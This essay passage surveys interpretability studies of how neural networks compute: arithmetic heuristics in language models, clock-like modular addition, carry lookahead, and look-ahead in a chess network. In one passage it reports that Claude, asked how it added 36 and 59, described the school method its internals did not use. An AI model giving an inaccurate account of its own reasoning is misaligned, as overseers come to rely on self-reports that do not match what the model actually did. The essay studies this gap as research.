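2. Work out what should go wrong without it. Here, accuracy should fall on problems with answers in that range.
3. Set the neuron's activation to zero or to its average, or replace it with its activation on a different input. Researchers call the last of these activation patching.
4. Compare the damage with the prediction, and with the damage from altering other neurons.

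Step 4 matters because damage to almost any part of a network can make it less accurate. Mallon and Franks used the same logic when they removed half of an ant's scent trail and checked whether colonies then accepted smaller nests. They changed what the ant sensed, while these researchers change what happens inside the network.

### Arithmetic with many partial rules

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) used such tests to study how language models add, subtract, multiply and divide. The models were GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two versions of Llama 3, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They had to answer short problems, such as "226 − 68 =", without writing out any steps.

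In the smaller Llama, a few attention heads copied the numbers and the operator to the end of the input, and neurons in the second half of the layers produced the answer. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5% of the total, were enough for each operation. Most of these neurons responded to a simple pattern, such as an even first number or a result in a certain range, and many directly raised the scores of answers that fitted the pattern.

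A group of neurons can identify the answer even if no single neuron does. Suppose one neuron raises the scores of answers from 150 to 180, another raises the scores of answers ending in 8, and a third raises the scores of answers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Only 158 fits all three rules, so it gets the highest total score. Nikankin and colleagues call this collection of partial rules a "bag of heuristics".

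When the researchers replaced the activations of everything outside the main arithmetic components with averages, the model kept 96% of its score for the correct answer, on a scale where averaging every component gives 0%. This figure measures how much of the behaviour the selected components explain, whatever rules they follow. Separately, 91% of the most important neurons matched at least one pattern on the researchers' list. A neuron matched a pattern if the problems that activated it overlapped by at least 60% with the problems that fitted the pattern.

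The better evidence for the partial rules comes from switching them off. Removing all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy on the problems they applied to from about 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and usually lowered it less on other problems. Accuracy did not fall to zero, partly because other types of neuron still pushed the model towards the right answer. Removing neurons of all the types relevant to a problem lowered accuracy much more than removing the same number of irrelevant ones.

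They also looked at why the model sometimes fails. Problems it got wrong had, if anything, more relevant neurons than problems it got right, but together those neurons gave slightly less support to the correct answer.

Pythia's developers had published copies of the model from different stages of training, so Nikankin and colleagues could see when the rules arose. They examined copies from step 23,000, the earliest that was good at arithmetic, to step 143,000. The final set of rules built up gradually, and the rules that lasted to the end made most of the heuristics' contribution throughout, 79% on average. Removing 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage. The heuristics therefore do not seem to have replaced some other method during this period, although the study did not cover training before step 23,000.

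Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, found a core of neurons in three Llama 3 models that were used for arithmetic in all three formats tested, including word problems and code, and that followed the same kinds of pattern in each. When a model solved a problem in one format but not in another, they copied these neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected most of the failures, including more than 97% of those in addition and subtraction. However, the copied activations may already have contained the answer, so the experiment is better evidence that these neurons control the output than of how they calculate it.

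Partial rules also appear when language models compare quantities. To decide whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is longer, a model could convert both to the same unit, or it could rely on two cues: which number is larger and which unit is larger. Here the cues conflict. In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) compared how well each account predicted the preferences of a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base. When two metric lengths were close, the two cues explained 76% of the variation in its preferences and the true difference in length explained 2%. Changing the activations associated with the cues also shifted the model's answers more than changing those associated with the other explanations they tested.

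### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Anthropic's 2025 study of its model Claude 3.5 Haiku, in Transformer Circuits Thread, describes how the model adds numbers using a mixture of rough and exact methods. The study traced features, which are patterns of activity that respond to something recognisable. When the model added 36 and 59, one set of features estimated that the sum was near 92. Another worked like a table of one-digit sums and used 6 + 9 to get the last digit, 5. The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is the right answer.

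The rough estimate only has to be within 5 of the true sum for this to work. If it were further off, the answer should be wrong by a multiple of 10.

The researchers also found the feature for "6 + 9" active in text that contained no sums. In a list of academic references, the model used it to predict that volume 36 of a journal came out in 1995. The journal was founded in 1960, so the year of a volume is 1959 plus its number. Replacing the feature with the one for "9 + 9" changed the prediction to 1998, as it should under the proposed rule.

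When the researchers asked Claude how it had added the numbers, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens. This is the method taught in schools, but the researchers found no sign that the model had used it. The model probably learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and separately learned to add.

### An exact algorithm

Some networks learn a method that is always right. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied small transformers trained on modular addition, in which numbers return to 0 at a limit p. On a clock, for example, the limit is 12, so five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock.

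The networks had learned to add by rotating around a circle. Let ω be 2πk/p, where k is a whole number. To add a and b, the network does the following:

1. It represents a and b by the cosines and sines of the angles ωa and ωb.
2. It combines them using standard identities, such as cos(ω(a + b)) = cos(ωa)cos(ωb) − sin(ωa)sin(ωb).
3. It gives each possible answer c a score of cos(ω(a + b − c)).

On the clock, nine o'clock is at 270° and five hours is 150°. They add up to 420°, which is the same direction as 60°, or two o'clock. If p is a prime number, the right answer scores 1 and every other answer scores less, but the margin can be tiny. When p is 101, the second-best answer scores about 0.998. The network therefore adds up the scores for several values of k, whose waves all peak together only at the right answer. *Grokking modular arithmetic*, another paper from 2023, derived the parameters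 of a similar network mathematically and reached the same conclusion.

This algorithm does not fail on any particular kind of problem, so it is not a heuristic. The networks first memorised the training examples, then gradually built the algorithm, and finally lost the memorising components. Their accuracy on new problems rose suddenly late in training, but the algorithm had been forming for some time.

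Even when a network solves a task exactly, its answers don't show which algorithm it uses. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) describes earlier work by Zhong and colleagues, who found that transformers learn modular addition by either of two algorithms, which they called "Clock" and "Pizza".

### A rival account of ordinary addition

Large language models may also use a version of the clock method. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1-8B add numbers below 100. They found that the models represent each number as a point on a helix that combines a straight line with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. In GPT-J, attention heads bring the helices for the two numbers together, some later layers combine them into the helix for the sum, and the last layers convert that helix into an answer.

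Nikankin and colleagues had also examined GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and concluded that neither model used such an algorithm. Both accounts may be partly right. A neuron that responds to even numbers looks like a separate heuristic in isolation, but it could equally be taking its input from the circle that repeats every 2 numbers. Claude's last-digit table and rough estimate also fit either account.

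Neither account is complete. A perfectly executed clock algorithm would make no mistakes, yet GPT-J got only 80.5% of these sums right. The helix also explained some other tasks, such as division, less well than addition. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) reviews the evidence for both kinds of explanation and says that reaching a unified understanding is still an open problem.

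### The carrying heuristic

The clearest example of a heuristic in a language model concerns carrying in addition. People add from right to left, so they know about each carry before they need it. Language models write from left to right, and some write one digit at a time. To answer 147 + 255, such a model must write the first digit before it has worked out the others.

*The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) argues that Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B add numbers using a heuristic that looks only one digit ahead to predict carries. If the next pair of digits adds up to 10 or more, there will be a carry, and if it adds up to 8 or less, there cannot be one. In 147 + 255, the middle digits add up to 9, so the carry depends on the last digits, which the heuristic ignores. The model therefore has to guess whether the answer starts with 3 or 4.

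The researchers tested this with five sets of 100 problems. The models had trouble with the first digit in the two sets where the middle digits added up to 9 and did well on the other three. Probes of the models' activations also suggested that the models had little information about the last digit while writing the first.

Baeumel and colleagues calculated that the rule should get the first digit right 97.4% of the time, and the models scored between 94.6% and 98%. But they treated all 19 possible sums of two digits as equally likely. In fact, 10 of the 100 possible pairs add up to 9, so a model that guessed in those cases would be right about 95% of the time on random problems. Most of the scores were higher than that, perhaps because the models had a little information about the last digit. The rule therefore predicts the location of errors better than their number.

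This rule shows the properties Wimsatt attributes to heuristics more clearly than the other examples do. It takes little computation, because it checks only one pair of digits even when a carry could pass through many pairs. Its errors are systematic, since they occur when the next two digits add up to 9. It also replaces the question of whether the rest of the sum will produce a carry with the easier question of whether the next two digits will.

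Looking one digit ahead works better for some addition problems than for others. When a model adds four numbers, the carry can be as large as 3, and looking one digit ahead doesn't determine the carry for 9 of the 37 possible digit sums. Consistent with this, the models' accuracy fell steeply as the problems included more numbers. The evidence that the models use this heuristic comes from their errors and from probes, and switching off the components responsible would be a stronger test.

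### Look-ahead in a chess network

Chess players use heuristics such as keeping the king safe, but they also think ahead. The chess program Leela Chess Zero normally combines a neural network with a separate search through possible moves. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network alone in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. Given a single position, the network immediately outputs a probability for every legal move. Even without the search, it plays at a rating of over 2600 on the website Lichess.

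The researchers selected about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker version did not. They made a small change to each position, such as removing a piece, that strongly affected Leela's choice of move but hardly affected the weaker version's. This made them more likely to find something other than simple heuristics. Leela keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could copy one square's activations from a run on the altered position into a run on the original.

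The square where the player's second move would land was unusually important, although the network only had to output the first move. Patching the network's activations there in one of the middle layers reduced the odds of the correct move by enough to lower a 50% probability to 13%. Patching the most influential square other than this one, the altered square and the square where the first move would land would typically have lowered it to only about 37%. A probe could also identify the player's second move with 92% accuracy.

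Later studies support and extend this finding. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line of play, but that its look-ahead behavior varies greatly with the position. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, broke the network's computation into simpler parts and also found that it considers possibilities in parallel.

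The network does not always play the move it finds by looking ahead. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move the network would choose if it stopped after each layer. In thousands of puzzles, the correct move was the top choice partway through, but the final layers replaced it, usually with a quieter move. The signs of look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues had found were still present in these puzzles. Most of the puzzles required a sacrifice, which suggests that a preference for safe play overrode the correct move.

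To test this, Sandmann and colleagues shifted the network's activations away from safe play, and it then solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had got wrong in this way. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the network solved 519 more with this change but failed 129 that it had solved before. It also solved about a third of the puzzles that it had not solved at any layer, so the change did more than stop the final layers from overriding good moves. Still, the preference for safety behaves like a heuristic, because it is sensible in most games and fails predictably when the winning move looks reckless.

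Looking a few moves ahead is usually a heuristic too, because only a search to the end of the game can guarantee the best move. Leela's network also did not develop this heuristic entirely on its own. It learns from games that Leela plays against itself, but it learns to predict the moves that Leela's search program favours, and people wrote that program.

### Four things that look alike

When a network gives good answers, people often disagree about whether it has "really" learned the task or only memorised it. There are more possibilities than that:

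| | What the network has | What would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Heuristic | A cheap rule that usually works | It succeeds on new cases, and its errors cluster where the rule should fail |
| Memorised answer | A stored response to a particular input | It succeeds on cases from its training but not on similar new ones |
| Exact algorithm | A procedure that is right in every case it covers | Errors do not cluster where a shortcut would fail, and changing an intermediate result changes the answer exactly as the procedure requires |
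| Rule copied from human text | A rule that people had already written down | Similar networks do not develop the rule if their training text leaves it out |

A network can have a copied heuristic or a copied algorithm, because copying concerns where a rule came from, while the other rows concern how it works. The advice to check a car's battery first is a copied heuristic, while a model that really carried the 1 as schoolchildren do might be using a copied algorithm. Asking a model is not enough to establish which method it uses. When asked about 36 + 59, Claude could describe the school method, which it had presumably learned from text, while using another.

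A memorised answer can also be part of a more general rule. Claude's stored answer to the one-digit sum 6 + 9 gives the last digit in 100 of the 10,000 possible sums of two numbers below 100, or 200 if it also covers 9 + 6. Researchers can test whether a network has memorised whole problems by keeping some of them out of its training. This is easy with modular addition but harder with a large language model, because its training text may contain almost any short sum.

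It can be hard to tell a heuristic from an exact algorithm by errors alone, because a network may run an exact algorithm imprecisely. In that case, the errors should depend on things such as how close the two best scores are. In the carrying example, they depend instead on whether two digits add up to 9, which matters to the shortcut but would not matter to ordinary right-to-left addition.

Retraining a large model without certain texts would be the most convincing test for copying, but also the most expensive. Networks trained without human text are easier to study, but Leela shows that their training signal may still contain human knowledge. This makes it harder to tell whether a learned rule was absent from the starting material.

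### Limits of looking inside

Explanations of networks are usually partial. Anthropic says its method explains only part of what happens inside Claude. In the same study, when the model had to give the opposite of "small", an important step seemed to work by changing what the attention heads attended to, which the method could not detect. Some interventions also had to be several times stronger than the model's normal activity to have the expected effect. At that strength, a component may be able to change an answer even if it did not determine the original one.

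The choice of what to study also affects the explanation. Nikankin and colleagues looked at single neurons and found many heuristics, while Kantamneni and Tegmark looked at how the model represents numbers and found an algorithm. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that people defined their categories of heuristic, so they could miss rules that make no sense to people. They also warn that models that split numbers into single digits might work differently. They selected sums that the models got right, and Jenner and colleagues selected puzzles that Leela solved, so both studies are better evidence about successes than about typical behaviour.

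Finally, most of the detailed results come from fairly small networks. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) reports that the exact algorithm for modular addition came from a single-layer transformer, and Leela's network has 109 million parameters, compared with billions in the language models. Larger models learn many tasks at once and may combine several methods for each. They also often write out their working before they answer. A model that adds two numbers by heuristics when it must answer immediately may use the method taught in school when it can write out the steps.
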